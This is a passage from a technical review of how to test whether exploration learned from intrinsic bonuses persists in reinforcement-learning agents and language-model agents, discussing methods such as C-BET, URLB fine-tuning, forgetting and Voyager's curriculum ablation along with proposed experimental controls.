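| SMM, APT and MaxEnt | Visit states that are rare in the data so far | Different states become rare as the agent collects more data |
| CIC | Behave differently for each of many "skill" codes | Distinct skills need not spread the agent evenly over the rooms |

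In the samples of 50 trajectories mentioned earlier, saved policies from several of the five methods often concentrated on one region at a time. Further maps from the start, two middle points and the end of training showed the same pattern.

Episodes last 15 steps, so an agent can see at most 16 of the 129 states in a single run. Broad coverage therefore requires different runs to go to different rooms, which a policy without memory can achieve by choosing between the corridors at random. As a result, the maps show whether a policy spreads its runs across the rooms, but not whether it searches methodically within a run.

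ROVER is designed to produce such a spread. Let d(s) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state s, with later steps in an episode counting for less. In a small grid, ROVER looks for the policy that minimises

J = Σ d(s)²

A policy that divides its time equally among four places has J = 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, while one that spends 97% of its time in one place and 1% in each of the others has J ≈ 0.94. Unlike a count bonus, this objective is stationary, because J depends on where the current policy goes, not on how often earlier policies went there. An even spread therefore still scores well after the agent has visited every place.

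ROVER has to estimate d(s) with a learned model of the environment. The model predicts values close to zero for actions unlike any in its data, which makes J look small. Pratticò and colleagues therefore added an artificial "sink" state, which absorbs whatever the model cannot predict and carries a penalty. They tested this by fitting the model only to the latest batch of data. The policy trained with the sink expanded into new rooms while still covering the old ones, whereas the policy trained without it repeatedly lost and rediscovered the first few rooms.

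The experiments also included a maze with 108 states and a set of five connected rooms with 109 states. Fresh runs of ROVER's final policy reached every state with roughly a tenth of the samples that pretraining had needed. In the five-room environment, the other methods also found every room during training, but their final policies did not reliably visit them all.

Judging the methods by their training data can change their ranking. When the researchers trained new agents only on stored data, one learning algorithm did better on average with CIC's data than with ROVER's for the two most distant goals, though results varied widely between runs.

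The evidence on final policies has several limits. Pratticò and colleagues chose the checkpoints for the main comparison themselves, from either near full coverage or near the end of training. They compared the policies in Middle Room by eye, using maps. They also built the environments with bottlenecks that trouble existing methods, so narrow policies may be less common elsewhere. Most important for persistence, they sampled each policy only in the environment where it had trained. ROVER's even coverage could therefore come from learned routes, and its agents might not explore a new environment.

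### Frozen policies in unfamiliar places

Parisi and colleagues did test frozen policies in unfamiliar places. Their method, C-BET, gives a bonus for reaching rare states through rare changes to the environment:

i = 1 / (N(s′) + N(c))

where N(s′) counts visits to the new state and N(c) counts how often the same change has occurred. Unlocking a door earns more than taking another step along a corridor, because the agent has to find the key first.

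Parisi and colleagues trained agents on the bonus alone in three MiniGrid environments. One had locked and unlocked doors, a key and a ball, another added a box, and the third was a series of rooms. They then ran the frozen policies for 100 episodes in each of ten environments. They describe seven of the ten as new, although their list implies eight. MiniGrid generates a new layout for every episode, so the agents could not repeat a fixed route even in familiar environments.

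The C-BET policies interacted with objects and reached goals in all ten environments, including mazes with keys hidden in boxes, an arrangement the agents had not seen in training. Policies trained on three bonuses that depend on prediction models did little better than a random policy. These bonuses were random network distillation, a reward for errors in predicting the next state, and RIDE, which rewards large changes in a learned representation of the state.

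C-BET also did best in the simulated apartment test described earlier, which ran 500-step episodes in the Habitat simulator. It visited more than twice as many states as any policy trained on another bonus. The random policy, which often beat those other policies, is a weak baseline. An agent in Habitat can only move forward, turn left or turn right, so a random policy spends two-thirds of its steps turning on the spot.

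C-BET is the best evidence here that training on a bonus can leave a tendency to explore in the weights, but it is less clear what kind of tendency this is. In the MiniGrid tests, C-BET policies moved forward in 51.5% of steps and tried to pick up, drop or toggle something in 23.8%. With seven actions available, a random policy would try one of those three in 43% of steps. C-BET therefore changed more things with fewer attempts, perhaps because it had learned when an attempt would work. It may also have walked further and come across more objects. A control that picks actions at random in the same proportions as C-BET would help distinguish these explanations.

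Another experiment by Parisi and colleagues shows how much a habit can affect the score. They pretrained agents in rooms containing a ball that changed colour whenever the agent chose "drop". For agents with a plain count bonus, this distraction raised the average success rate in the ten test environments from 9.7% to 17.9%. The agents had learned to drop things more often, but they also toggled much less and moved forward more, because the distraction had broken a habit of toggling that kept them from making progress.

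### When the bonus fades too soon

The agents trained with prediction bonuses may never have learned to explore, so their poor results do not show that exploration fails to persist. MiniGrid's rules are simple and deterministic, so the networks quickly learned to predict what would happen, and the bonus faded before the policies had time to learn. Once every action earns zero bonus, any policy is optimal, including a random one.

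C-BET avoids this by erasing its counts with a probability of 0.001 at every step. Erasing them at the start of every episode, though simpler, can make the agent neglect some states. Parisi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts in A and can go to B or D. From B it can move back and forth between B and C, but it cannot leave D. Suppose the bonus is 1/N, where N counts visits in the current episode, including the present one. Four steps through B, C, B and C earn 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ = 3, while four steps in D earn 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ ≈ 2.08. Because the counts restart in every episode, the agent will always prefer B and never learn to visit D.

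When the researchers trained C-BET in the simple set of rooms without randomly resetting its counts, its action probabilities became almost equal. Their normalised entropy, which is 1 for a random policy, was 0.99, compared with 0.75 with resets. The average success rate in the test environments fell from 11.4% with resets to 1.7% without them. This supports the explanation that a vanishing bonus leaves a nearly random policy. The vanishing bonus does not explain all of C-BET's advantage, since agents with a plain count bonus still transferred less well even with resets.

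Testing a policy in its training environment first helps distinguish an exploratory tendency that was lost from one that never formed. The experimenter can freeze checkpoints from throughout training, starting while the bonus is still large, and run each one there before trying the new environment. If every checkpoint behaves like a random policy in the training environment, a poor result in the new one is not evidence about persistence. If an early checkpoint explores well and a late one does not, training produced the tendency and then erased it. A policy that explores well in the training environment but not in the new one has probably learned something specific to the training environment.

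Parisi and colleagues then trained agents on tasks in the new environments, and C-BET agents often learned faster. These learning curves don't measure persistence, because the frozen exploration policy remained part of each agent as a fixed bias that further training could not erase. The bias also did not guarantee exploration. In the largest set of rooms, the frozen C-BET policy sometimes reached the goal by itself, but no agent learned the task, because the untrained task policy interfered with the exploration policy.

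### Why novelty-seeking needs memory

A policy without memory may do well in a new environment without seeking novelty, because it chooses each action from the current observation alone. Suppose two agents with the same memoryless policy reach the same fork in a corridor, but one has just explored the left branch and the other the right. If the fork looks the same to both, they have the same probability of turning left, even though the left branch is new to only one of them.

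The environment can sometimes record where an agent has been, even if its policy has no memory. An open door may show that the agent has been through it, and an empty table may show that it has taken the key. A memoryless policy that heads for closed doors could then explore a building quite systematically. A policy could also do this if the experimenter included visit counts among its inputs. To test whether a policy seeks novelty without such help, the experimenter has to remove these traces, or at least make visited and unvisited places look alike.

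A memoryless policy can still have an exploratory disposition, such as spreading its runs at random over many rooms or repeatedly approaching the kinds of object that earned a bonus in training. The policies of Groth and colleagues and the kind that ROVER searches for are memoryless. Groth and colleagues' robot arm stopped lifting the red cube only because training kept changing the policy's weights. If they had frozen the policy while it was still lifting the cube, its tendency to do so would not have faded. C-BET's policy includes an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next, so it could in principle keep track of where it has been, but its coverage scores do not show whether it did.

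It also matters whether the policy's memory is reset between episodes. Standard training code clears it at the start of each episode, so the policy has no record of earlier visits to the environment. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, instead trained a policy, ULEE, on several consecutive episodes in the same environment. ULEE chooses each action using the full history of observations, actions and rewards across those episodes. It trains on goals the system generates, and it has to discover what each goal is.

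The system judges the difficulty of a goal by how often the policy fails to reach it in the last K of H episodes:

difficulty = 1 − average success in the last K episodes

The earlier episodes do not count towards difficulty, so the agent has time to search and adapt. Training then concentrates on goals that are neither too easy nor too hard. Pappalardo tested the policy on 100,000 combinations of goals, rules and objects held back from a set of a million, and reports better exploration, including with new rules and maps.

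ULEE shows how to give a frozen policy enough memory to search, but its agent probably explores because searching for hidden goals earned it reward in training. Even a test with no reward could prompt such an agent to keep searching, because in training a long run of zero rewards meant that it had not yet found the goal. The experimenter could compare this test with one that gives a single reward early on. If exploration drops sharply after the reward, the agent was probably looking for a goal.

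### A two-arm test for memory

A small maze with two arms and no reward in either can show whether memory affects an agent's choices. The experimenter lets the agent enter one arm, returns it to the start, and lets it choose again. An agent that prefers unvisited places should go to the other arm.

Suppose a memoryless policy chooses left with probability p each time. It can alternate by going left then right, or right then left, so its rate of alternation is

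p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This can also be written as ½ − 2(p − ½)², which peaks at 0.5 when p = 0.5. A policy that goes left 70% of the time will alternate in 42% of trials, and one that goes left 90% of the time will alternate in 18%. A rate reliably above half therefore requires memory, because a fixed preference for one arm can't produce it.

The calculation assumes that p is the same for both choices. If the agent walks back by itself, it may arrive facing another way, see something different and choose with a different probability. With p = 0.9 on the first choice and 0.1 on the second, even a memoryless policy would alternate 82% of the time. The experimenter should therefore put the agent back in the same position, remove any trace of the first visit, and hide any clock or step counter. The return must also happen within one episode, because a normal reset would clear the memory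 the test is meant to detect.

The experimenter should run each pair of choices in a fresh maze, after clearing the agent's memory of the previous one. Otherwise both arms are familiar by the third choice, and a novelty-seeking agent has no reason to prefer either. Over 100 mazes, a memoryless policy has at most about a 4% chance of alternating in 59 or more. An agent that alternates in 70 is almost certainly using memory. A low rate is harder to interpret, since an agent may remember the first arm and prefer to return to it.

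A high rate does not establish novelty-seeking, because the agent may have learned a routine of turning the opposite way each time. A third arm makes such routines easier to detect. The experimenter blocks arms so that the agent has to visit two of the three, in random order, and then opens all three. The expected results differ:

| What guides the third choice | Chance of entering the unvisited arm |
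|---|---|
| Any fixed preference, without memory | 1/3 |
| Avoiding the last arm and choosing randomly between the other two | 1/2 |
| Moving through the arms in a fixed rotation | 1/2 |
| Always choosing the arm not yet visited | 1 |

The rotation succeeds only half the time because the forced order matches it in half the mazes. If the rotation runs left, middle, right, an agent that has visited left and then middle will go on to the right arm, which is new, but one that has visited middle and then left will return to the middle. A score well above one half would rule out both routines, though the agent might still have learned to check unvisited arms because doing so once led to a reward.

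## Fine-tuning on task reward after reward-free pretraining

A frozen-policy test measures exploration at one checkpoint, so it can't show how long the exploration would last if the agent kept learning. To find out, the experimenter can stop the bonus, train the same agent on a task reward, and track its exploration as the weights change.

### The benchmark and its score

The usual starting point is URLB, the 2021 benchmark introduced earlier, which trains an agent for 2 million steps on the bonus and then 100,000 on a task reward. Laskin and colleagues save checkpoints after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps of pretraining and fine-tune from each one. The agent keeps its pretrained actor, which chooses actions, and its pretrained critic, which estimates future reward. If it sees images, it also keeps its encoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers.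 The store of past experience starts empty, so the agent cannot train on old bonuses. But the critic has learned only from bonuses, so at first it will train the actor to keep pursuing them.

The benchmark's score is the task reward the agent earns after fine-tuning, as a share of what the same learning algorithm earns after 2 million steps on the task alone. This score does not measure whether exploration persisted, because good motor skills can also raise it. On the walking task, a simulated four-legged robot averaged 229 points before normalisation with no pretraining. It averaged 826 after full pretraining with random network distillation and 143 after full pretraining on errors in predicting the next state. The low score is also ambiguous, because that agent may have explored too much to walk steadily or may have learned nothing useful.

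In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pretraining left the score unchanged or made it worse. The score also does not show whether the later policies had stopped exploring, as some frozen policies do.

### Tracking the decay

The experimenter needs to measure exploration at every fine-tuning checkpoint by running the frozen-policy test on a copy of the agent, once with URLB's action noise and once without. Logging off-task investigation, meaning investigation of places where the task gives no reward, is also useful during fine-tuning itself.

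The control is an agent that received shuffled bonuses in pretraining and then the same fine-tuning. Let X(t) be the number of extra cells that the bonus-trained agent visits compared with this control after t steps of fine-tuning. A simple curve to fit is

X(t) = a + b · 2^(−t/h)

where h is the time in which the temporary part of the effect halves, b is the initial size of that part, and a is the part that does not fade. Suppose a = 0, b = 32 cells and h = 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps the excess is 16 cells, and after 100,000 steps, where the benchmark stops, it is 1 cell. An experimenter who tested only the final checkpoint would report that nothing persisted. If a were 10 instead, the excess would level off at about 10 cells, which would be evidence of a lasting tendency. Real curves may have another shape, so the raw scores should appear beside the fitted curve.

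*Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* comes close to measuring such a decay. The researchers pretrained the four-legged robot with random network distillation, fine-tuned it on four tasks, and computed how much intrinsic reward its behaviour would still have earned. After 10,000 steps, a tenth of the way through fine-tuning, this reward was 46% of the pretraining average for walking, 55% for jumping, 59% for running and 74% for standing. The largest drop had occurred by then, so checkpoints should be closest together at the start.

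The percentages are not retention ratios, because the experiment had no control that never received the bonus. Only a tenth of the bonus's effect remained in the walking agent if such a control would have earned 40% of the pretraining average, but two-fifths remained if it would have earned 10%. The results also come from only three runs per task. Anyone repeating the measurement should freeze the predictor network that computes the intrinsic reward, because if it keeps learning, the reward will fall even when the agent's behaviour stays the same.

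The same researchers tried to slow the loss with an add-on that shows the agent parts of its past experience at every step. With the add-on, the walking agent kept 59% of its intrinsic reward and the jumping agent 66%, but the standing agent kept 68%, less than without it. Any improvement may depend partly on the stored experience, so an experimenter would also have to remove that experience to find out what the weights retain.

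### Three kinds of task reward

How quickly exploration declines depends on the task. The reward can be neutral towards exploration, favour it or penalise it, and running all three versions helps researchers distinguish explanations that they could not distinguish with one. In a 100-cell grid, the neutral version could give zero reward at every step. The version that favours exploration could hide a goal in a different cell in every episode. The version that penalises it could subtract a small amount each time the agent enters a cell for the first time in that episode.

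The table lists the curve each explanation predicts for X(t), the excess over the control. These predictions come from reasoning about the explanations, not from measurements.

| Explanation | Zero reward | Goal that moves every episode | Cost for each new cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing persists, or the exploration is leftover randomness or inherited behaviour | Near zero from the first checkpoints | Near zero from the first checkpoints | Near zero from the first checkpoints |
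| Novelty-seeking | Declines slowly or levels off above zero | Stays above zero, even after the agent finds the goal in an episode | Declines as training suppresses it |
| Instrumental exploration | Stays high, because the agent has not yet found a reward | Shrinks as the control also learns to search | Declines quickly once the agent learns that searching gains nothing |
| Habit | Stays high in the old layout and near zero in a new one | Lasts only if the routine happens to lead to goals | Declines on routes the agent uses and may survive elsewhere |
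| Old bonuses in the critic | Declines as the old estimates shrink | Declines in the same way, even while both agents learn to search | Declines quickly, and sooner if the experimenter resets the critic |

Ordinary task rewards often encourage some kinds of exploration and discourage others. Rewarding a robot for walking, for example, may increase the ground it covers but discourage it from stopping to investigate anything. A drop in exploration after fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret, because the task reward may have trained the exploration away or the exploration may have depended on the intrinsic bonus all along.

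### Drift under zero reward

A zero reward is the cleanest case because no behaviour earns more than any other, so the task reward can neither sustain exploration nor punish it. A constant nonzero reward is equally neutral only when every episode has the same length. If the agent can end an episode early, +1 per step favours longer episodes and −1 favours shorter ones. A constant nonzero reward also forces the critic to learn new estimates. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, which makes each step count for 1% less than the one before, a reward of 1 per step over a very long episode adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. While the critic's estimates move from their old values towards 100, errors in them can make some actions look better than others.

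Even with zero reward, the weights keep changing. Each complete update of a one-step critic replaces the estimate for an action with γ times the estimate for what comes next:

Q_new(s, a) = γ · Q_old(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action the policy takes there. After 69 complete updates with γ = 0.99, the old bonuses count for half as much as they did. The ranking of the actions can survive for longer, because the actor responds to differences between the estimates, however small. The old bonuses stop guiding the actor only when those differences are smaller than the network's errors.

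Other parts of the training algorithm can change the policy. Many algorithms include an entropy term, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities even. With no other reward, this term gradually pushes the policy towards random behaviour, which can raise coverage in a small environment. Some implementations also rescale each batch of learning signals to a standard size, which turns tiny errors into full-sized random updates when the true signal is zero. The experimenter can switch off both, and train the control under zero reward too to measure any remaining drift.

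Zero reward doesn't rule out instrumental exploration, so the comparison with a single early reward, suggested for frozen policies, is useful here too.

### Forgetting

The main confound in fine-tuning is forgetting. A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so learning in one situation can change behaviour in another, even if the reward there has not changed. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied agents that were good at the later parts of a task but had to master the earlier parts first. The agents often lost their skill at the later parts before they reached them.

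Their smallest example is an agent that walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It observes a single number o, which is −c on the way out and +c on the way back, and moves right with probability

P(right) = σ(w · o + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability, and w and b are the two weights. The agent first trains only on the way back. Suppose it learns from zero weights to go left there 88% of the time, and then trains only on the way out until it goes right 88% of the time. If c = 0.1, the two observations are so similar that the agent does most of its learning by changing b, which affects both directions. Its chance of going left on the way back drops from 88% to about 13%. If c = 1, the changes to w and b cancel on the way back, and the chance stays at 88%. Wołczyk and colleagues' simulations agree with this calculation: forgetting was worse when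 c was small, and also when the apple was further away.

The same thing happened in large environments. In Montezuma's Revenge, Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent on the game from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it from the first room. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably while it learned the earlier rooms, and started to recover only when it reached Room 7 again, after about 20 million steps. In NetHack, a dungeon game with a new layout in every run, the pretrained agent scored over 5,000 points. Plain fine-tuning reduced its score to 647, below the 776 points scored by an agent trained from scratch.

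An exploratory tendency could disappear in the same way, without the agent learning that exploration is useless. To check, the experimenter can start test episodes in places that fine-tuning has not reached. Wołczyk and colleagues did something similar for NetHack skills by loading 200 saved games for each of two deeper levels and letting the agent continue. If exploration has dropped as much in unvisited places as in visited ones, interference between shared weights is a likely cause. Tracking a skill unrelated to exploration, such as opening doors, also helps. If the agent loses both together, the loss is probably general.

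Methods that limit forgetting offer another check. Wołczyk and colleagues compared four:

| Method | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | The old policy's action probabilities in a stored set of states |
| Kickstarting | The old policy's action probabilities in states the agent currently visits |
| Elastic weight consolidation | The weights that mattered most to the old behaviour |
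| Episodic memory | Old experience, mixed into the new training data |

Kickstarting worked best in NetHack, where it raised the score to 10,588. It failed in Montezuma's Revenge and in a four-stage robot task because it made the agent copy the old policy even in early states that policy had never learned to handle. Behavioural cloning worked best in both tasks, and with it the agent completed all four robot stages 80% of the time.

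For a persistence experiment, these methods are useful only in a separate arm, because behavioural cloning trains the agent to act as it did before and so helps it keep exploring. The plain arm measures how long exploration lasts without that help. If agents in the plain arm stop exploring and agents trained with behavioural cloning continue, this shows that the network could have kept the tendency while learning the task.

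Wołczyk and colleagues also mapped which rooms their agents visited in Montezuma's Revenge. The fine-tuned agents, with and without behavioural cloning, left the first room quickly even though pretraining had not included it. The agent trained from scratch took longer. Later in training, the fine-tuned agent with behavioural cloning visited a wider variety of rooms than the one without it. The researchers conclude that agents can also forget how to explore. But the agents received a random network distillation bonus throughout fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after a bonus is removed.

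Another way to avoid overwriting exploration is to store it outside the network that learns the task. Campos and colleagues (2021) do this with Behavior Transfer. According to the summary in *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference*, their agent uses the pretrained policy to explore alongside the policy that learns the task. It found better solutions than agents without pretraining, and adding ordinary fine-tuning helped further. But this doesn't show whether exploration persists in the new policy, because the agent can still explore by using the old one. Experimenters who use such an agent should also test the new policy with the old one disconnected.

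### The relearning test

When exploration has fallen to the control's level, the tendency may be gone, or the weights may still hold something that makes it easy to revive. The proposed relearning test restores the bonus after fine-tuning and measures how quickly exploration recovers. Three agents receive the same bonus from the same moment:

1. the agent that had the bonus in pretraining, lost it and went through fine-tuning;
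2. the control that had shuffled bonuses in pretraining and the same fine-tuning;
3. a fresh agent with random weights.

Experimenters have to reset all visit counts and predictor networks. Otherwise the first agent would receive almost no bonus in places it had seen during pretraining, and would seem slow to recover for that reason alone.

Wołczyk and colleagues use a measure of transfer between tasks that suits this comparison. With coverage in place of their success rate, it becomes

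S = (A_restored − A_comparison) / (1 − A_comparison)

where each A is an agent's average coverage over the recovery period, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the restored agent averages 0.70 and the fresh agent 0.50, S = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4. That looks like a substantial advantage. But suppose the control, which is receiving a meaningful bonus for the first time, averages 0.68. Compared with the control, S is only 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06. Nearly all of the advantage over the fresh agent would then come from general abilities, such as moving around without falling over.

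Fast recovery doesn't prove that the old behaviour has returned. In one stage of the robot task, Wołczyk and colleagues measured how likely the fine-tuned policy was to take the original policy's actions. The agent eventually relearned the stage, but these probabilities never returned to their original level, so it had found a different solution. The same measurement would help in a relearning test, because if the restored agent explores widely but is unlikely to take the actions of its earlier exploring policy, it has probably learned to explore again from scratch.

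Slow recovery is also ambiguous, because a network can become harder to train after long training on something else. The control has trained for just as long, so if it is also slower than the fresh agent, long prior training may explain the delay.

### Locating what carried over

An experimenter can test which part of a pretrained agent produces its exploration by copying only some parts into a new agent, giving all the others random weights, and measuring exploration before the new agent has found any task reward.

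| Part copied | What broader exploration would suggest |
|---|---|
| Actor | A tendency to choose certain actions |
| Encoder | A better ability to tell places and objects apart |
| World model | Knowledge of what actions do |
| Critic | Old bonuses that still guide the agent |

In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) trained agents partly on event sequences generated by a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. They then tested which pretrained parts were worth keeping for the benchmark's tasks. Keeping the world model raised task scores the most. Keeping the critic consistently lowered them, which the researchers attribute to the mismatch between intrinsic and task rewards.

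The pretrained actor's effect depended on the task. Keeping it helped slightly with the two-legged walker and a lot with the four-legged robot, where nearly every movement earns some reward. It lowered scores for the robot arm, which earns reward only near a target. Rajeswar and colleagues suggest that the actor may repeatedly drive the arm far from its starting position and past the target. If so, a low task score could mean that exploratory behaviour persisted. They measured task scores rather than exploration, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Logging the arm's positions during the first few thousand steps would test it.

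An agent can use knowledge of its own body to go straight to a goal, so the benefit of the world model is not evidence of an exploratory disposition. That knowledge also doesn't have to come from a bonus. Rajeswar and colleagues also pretrained on random actions, which was among the more effective approaches for the robot arm. Random-action pretraining would therefore be a good extra control in an experiment that transfers only the world model.

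Results from Laskin and colleagues suggest that the encoder matters too. Starting from random weights worked about as well as most kinds of pretraining when agents received exact positions and speeds, but worse when they received images. Pretraining therefore helps partly by teaching the agent to interpret images.

The parts are not fully separable, because an actor trained on one encoder's output would receive meaningless numbers from a new encoder with random weights. Its behaviour would then be poor evidence of what it had learned. To test the actor alone, the experimenter can use an agent that takes exact positions and speeds as input, or copy the same encoder into every experimental arm and vary only the actor.

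### Bonuses that fade within one run

In many training runs, the bonus fades gradually while the agent learns the task, so there is no separate pretraining phase. The agent's exploration then reflects both the current bonus and the stronger bonuses it received earlier. To separate these effects, the experimenter can compare the agent with others trained for equally long on a fixed bonus. Suppose the bonus weight β has faded from 1 to 0.25 and the agent visits 60 cells, while an agent trained at a constant 0.25 visits 45. The 15 extra cells are a lasting effect of the earlier, stronger bonus.

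A run that ends when β reaches zero does not test persistence, because the agent has had no time to learn without the bonus. Training should continue at β = 0 for several times the expected half-life of the effect. This also applies to methods with a formal guarantee, such as policy-invariant explicit shaping, described in *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025). This method reduces the bonus so that, by the end of training, the bonus no longer affects which policy is best. The guarantee covers only the best policy, so the agent's actual policy may still contain habits from earlier in training.

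### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Some bonuses leave the best policy unchanged without fading. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this for potential-based bonuses, in which the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and gives the agent

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. If γ = 1 and three rooms in a row have potentials 0, 1 and 2, the agent gains 1 for each room it enters on the way in and loses 1 for each room on the way out. Walking back and forth gains nothing. More generally, when the agent adds up the discounted bonuses over an episode, each potential it gains at one step cancels at the next. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

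Removing such a bonus shifts the correct value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change. An agent that had learned the task perfectly would therefore explore equally with and without the bonus, and the retention ratio's denominator would be zero. Ordinary novelty bonuses lack this property because they depend on how often the agent has visited a state.

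A potential-based bonus could still serve as a control, because it can lead the agent to useful places early in training without making exploration part of the best policy. If agents trained on an ordinary bonus keep exploring after its removal and agents trained on a potential-based version do not, wider early experience probably doesn't fully explain the persistence. The experimenter would have to check that both versions led to similarly broad experience.

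Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) adapts this idea so that it works with any intrinsic reward. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tested it on five MiniGrid tasks with three bonuses: one based on visit counts, one for unpredictable action choices and one for errors in predicting the next state. They trained agents on each bonus with and without GRM, along with agents that never received a bonus, and repeated every combination ten times. For four of the tasks, they compared where the finished agents spent their time:

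D = (1/N) · Σ |V(x) − V₀(x)|

Here V(x) is the number of steps that the agent with the bonus spent at position x, V₀(x) is the same count for the agent without it, and N is the number of steps in each test, which is 5,000. D is 0 if the two agents divide their time identically and 2 if they never occupy the same positions.

For the count bonus without GRM, D ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. Even late in training, agents with this bonus visited parts of the map that the task didn't require. GRM did not reliably bring the agents closer to the no-bonus policy. In an empty room where the agent only has to reach a corner, it raised D for the count bonus from 0.42 to 0.79. GRM is guaranteed only to leave the best policy unchanged, and the agents had not necessarily found that policy.

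It is unclear how much of D comes from the bonus. Two agents trained without a bonus could also take different routes to the same corner, and the study does not report D for such pairs. The largest D it reports, 0.99, comes from a task with two doors, in which the bonus for unpredictable actions had a weight of only 0.000001. With a weight that small, ordinary differences between training runs may account for much of the divergence.

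The study did not measure behaviour after further training without the bonus. Agents received the bonus until training ended, and the researchers then ran the finished policies without updating them. Because the policies did not take the bonus as an input, these runs amount to a frozen-policy test on the kinds of map used in training. A removal experiment could start from the same finished agents, set β to zero, and continue training them alongside the agents that never had a bonus. Computing D between pairs of no-bonus agents at each checkpoint would show how much divergence to expect by chance.

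## Removing prompts, curricula and tools from language-model agents

It is hard to find everything in a language-model agent's scaffold that encourages exploration, even though deleting any one part is easy. The encouragement may come from the main prompt, a curriculum, the agent's saved notes or an example in a tool's instructions.

Because the model's weights are fixed and keep no record of earlier runs, an agent that starts afresh without its scaffold is identical to a control that never had one. Such a test measures how much the model explores unaided. An experiment can test whether exploration persists only if it removes the scaffold partway through a run and lets the agent keep its conversation, notes or files.

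Suppose an agent opens 50 folders in a new file system when it has its full scaffold, and 20 when it has never had one. If the experimenter removes the scaffold partway through, the agent opens 38 folders when it keeps its notes and conversation, and 21 when the experimenter erases them. With the never-scaffolded agent as the control, the retention ratio is (38 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 0.6 with the saved text and (21 − 20) / (50 − 20) ≈ 0.03 without it. Nearly all of the persistence therefore comes from the saved text rather than the model.

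### The ablation series

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. The proposed series below goes from the full scaffold to an agent with no task. From the third row on, each condition also lacks everything removed in the rows above it. A file system with many folders the task does not require is a convenient setting, because the experimenter can measure both coverage and off-task investigation.

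| Condition | What the agent has | Control for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold | Everything | Repeated runs, to measure ordinary variation |
| Reworded prompt | The same instructions in other words, at equal length | Several different rewordings |
| No curriculum | One standing goal | A replay of goals recorded from another run |
| No exploration wording | A prompt without requests for novelty or discovery | Neutral text of the same length in the same place |
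| No memory or novelty feedback | No saved notes and no warnings about repetition | A plain list of visited places, and warnings at random times |
| Bare task | The task and the tools | A program that picks tool calls at random |
| No task | The tools and a way to stop | The same setup with an explicit request to explore |

The rewordings show how much the score changes with phrasing alone. If they shift coverage by up to five percentage points, a four-point drop after deleting the exploration wording is weak evidence that that wording mattered.

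Removing the curriculum takes away both the supply of goals and their novelty. The replay separates these effects because the agent still receives goals, but they no longer depend on where it has been. If coverage stays high under the replay but falls sharply under a single goal, the agent needed varied goals but not a curriculum that tracked its progress.

Deleting the exploration wording also shortens the prompt, which can itself change behaviour. Replacing the wording with neutral text, such as instructions for formatting commands, keeps the length the same.

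Erasing an agent's memory can reduce exploration simply because the agent can no longer tell which places are new. Replacing the memory with a plain list of visited places keeps that information but removes any goals or encouragement the agent may have written down. Giving repetition warnings at random times shows whether the agent responds to what the warnings say or to any interruption.

An agent given only a task may explore little because it finishes quickly. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) attributes gaps in agents' knowledge of their environments mainly to weak incentives to explore, since developers typically optimise agents to complete tasks in few interactions. The experimenter should therefore report exploration per step as well as in total, and leave the agent running for a while after it finishes the task.

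An agent with no task needs a way to stop. Otherwise the loop forces it to keep acting, and some of that activity will look like exploration.

The order of removal also matters when two parts do the same job, so the experimenter should remove each part separately from the full scaffold as well as removing the parts one after another.

### What Voyager's ablation measured

The best-known ablation of a curriculum comes from *Voyager*, the 2023 Minecraft agent. The curriculum prompt listed the agent's surroundings, its inventory, and the tasks it had completed and failed so far. Once the agent had completed 15 tasks, the system also added questions and answers about the game written by GPT-3.5, an older model. The prompt stated the goal "to discover as many diverse things as possible" and required the next task to be novel, interesting and not too hard. GPT-4 replied with one task, such as obtaining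 a wood log. The action agent had up to four rounds to write working code for it, and the system then added the task to the completed or failed list before GPT-4 chose the next one.

With this curriculum, Voyager found 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting. When the researchers replaced the curriculum with a random one, which picked each task from 101 items that Voyager had obtained earlier, the number of items discovered fell by 93%.

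The result shows how much the loop contributed, but the random curriculum still assigned varied items, though not in a sensible order. The researchers attribute the drop to this, because some tasks are too hard when attempted too early. An agent that has to make a diamond sword before it owns a pickaxe will fail however curious it is. A hand-written list of ten tasks leading to a diamond also did worse than the automatic curriculum, but that list supplied goals too.

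The comparison with other agent designs comes closer to removing the curriculum. The researchers gave three of them the single task "explore the world and get as many items as possible". ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, collected two to four items per run. Reflexion, which adds self-criticism, collected five in every run. AutoGPT, which splits a goal into smaller ones, collected 11 to 25. A general request to explore evidently worked less well than a stream of specific tasks.

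These agents also lacked other parts of Voyager that matter a great deal. Removing only the check on whether a task had succeeded cut the number of items Voyager discovered by 73%. This number therefore reflects both a tendency to seek new things and the ability to obtain them. It also favors behavior that the curriculum encouraged, since *VoyagerVision* points out that the curriculum prompt focused on collecting resources.

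None of these conditions removed the request to explore, so none tested whether GPT-4 explores without being asked. A better test would still have GPT-4 choose the tasks, but would delete every mention of novelty and discovery from its prompt and score its proposals before the agent attempts them. The share of proposals that differ from all completed tasks would measure GPT-4's choices without depending on the agent's code. Picking feasible tasks at random, as a comparison, would show how much novelty arises by chance.

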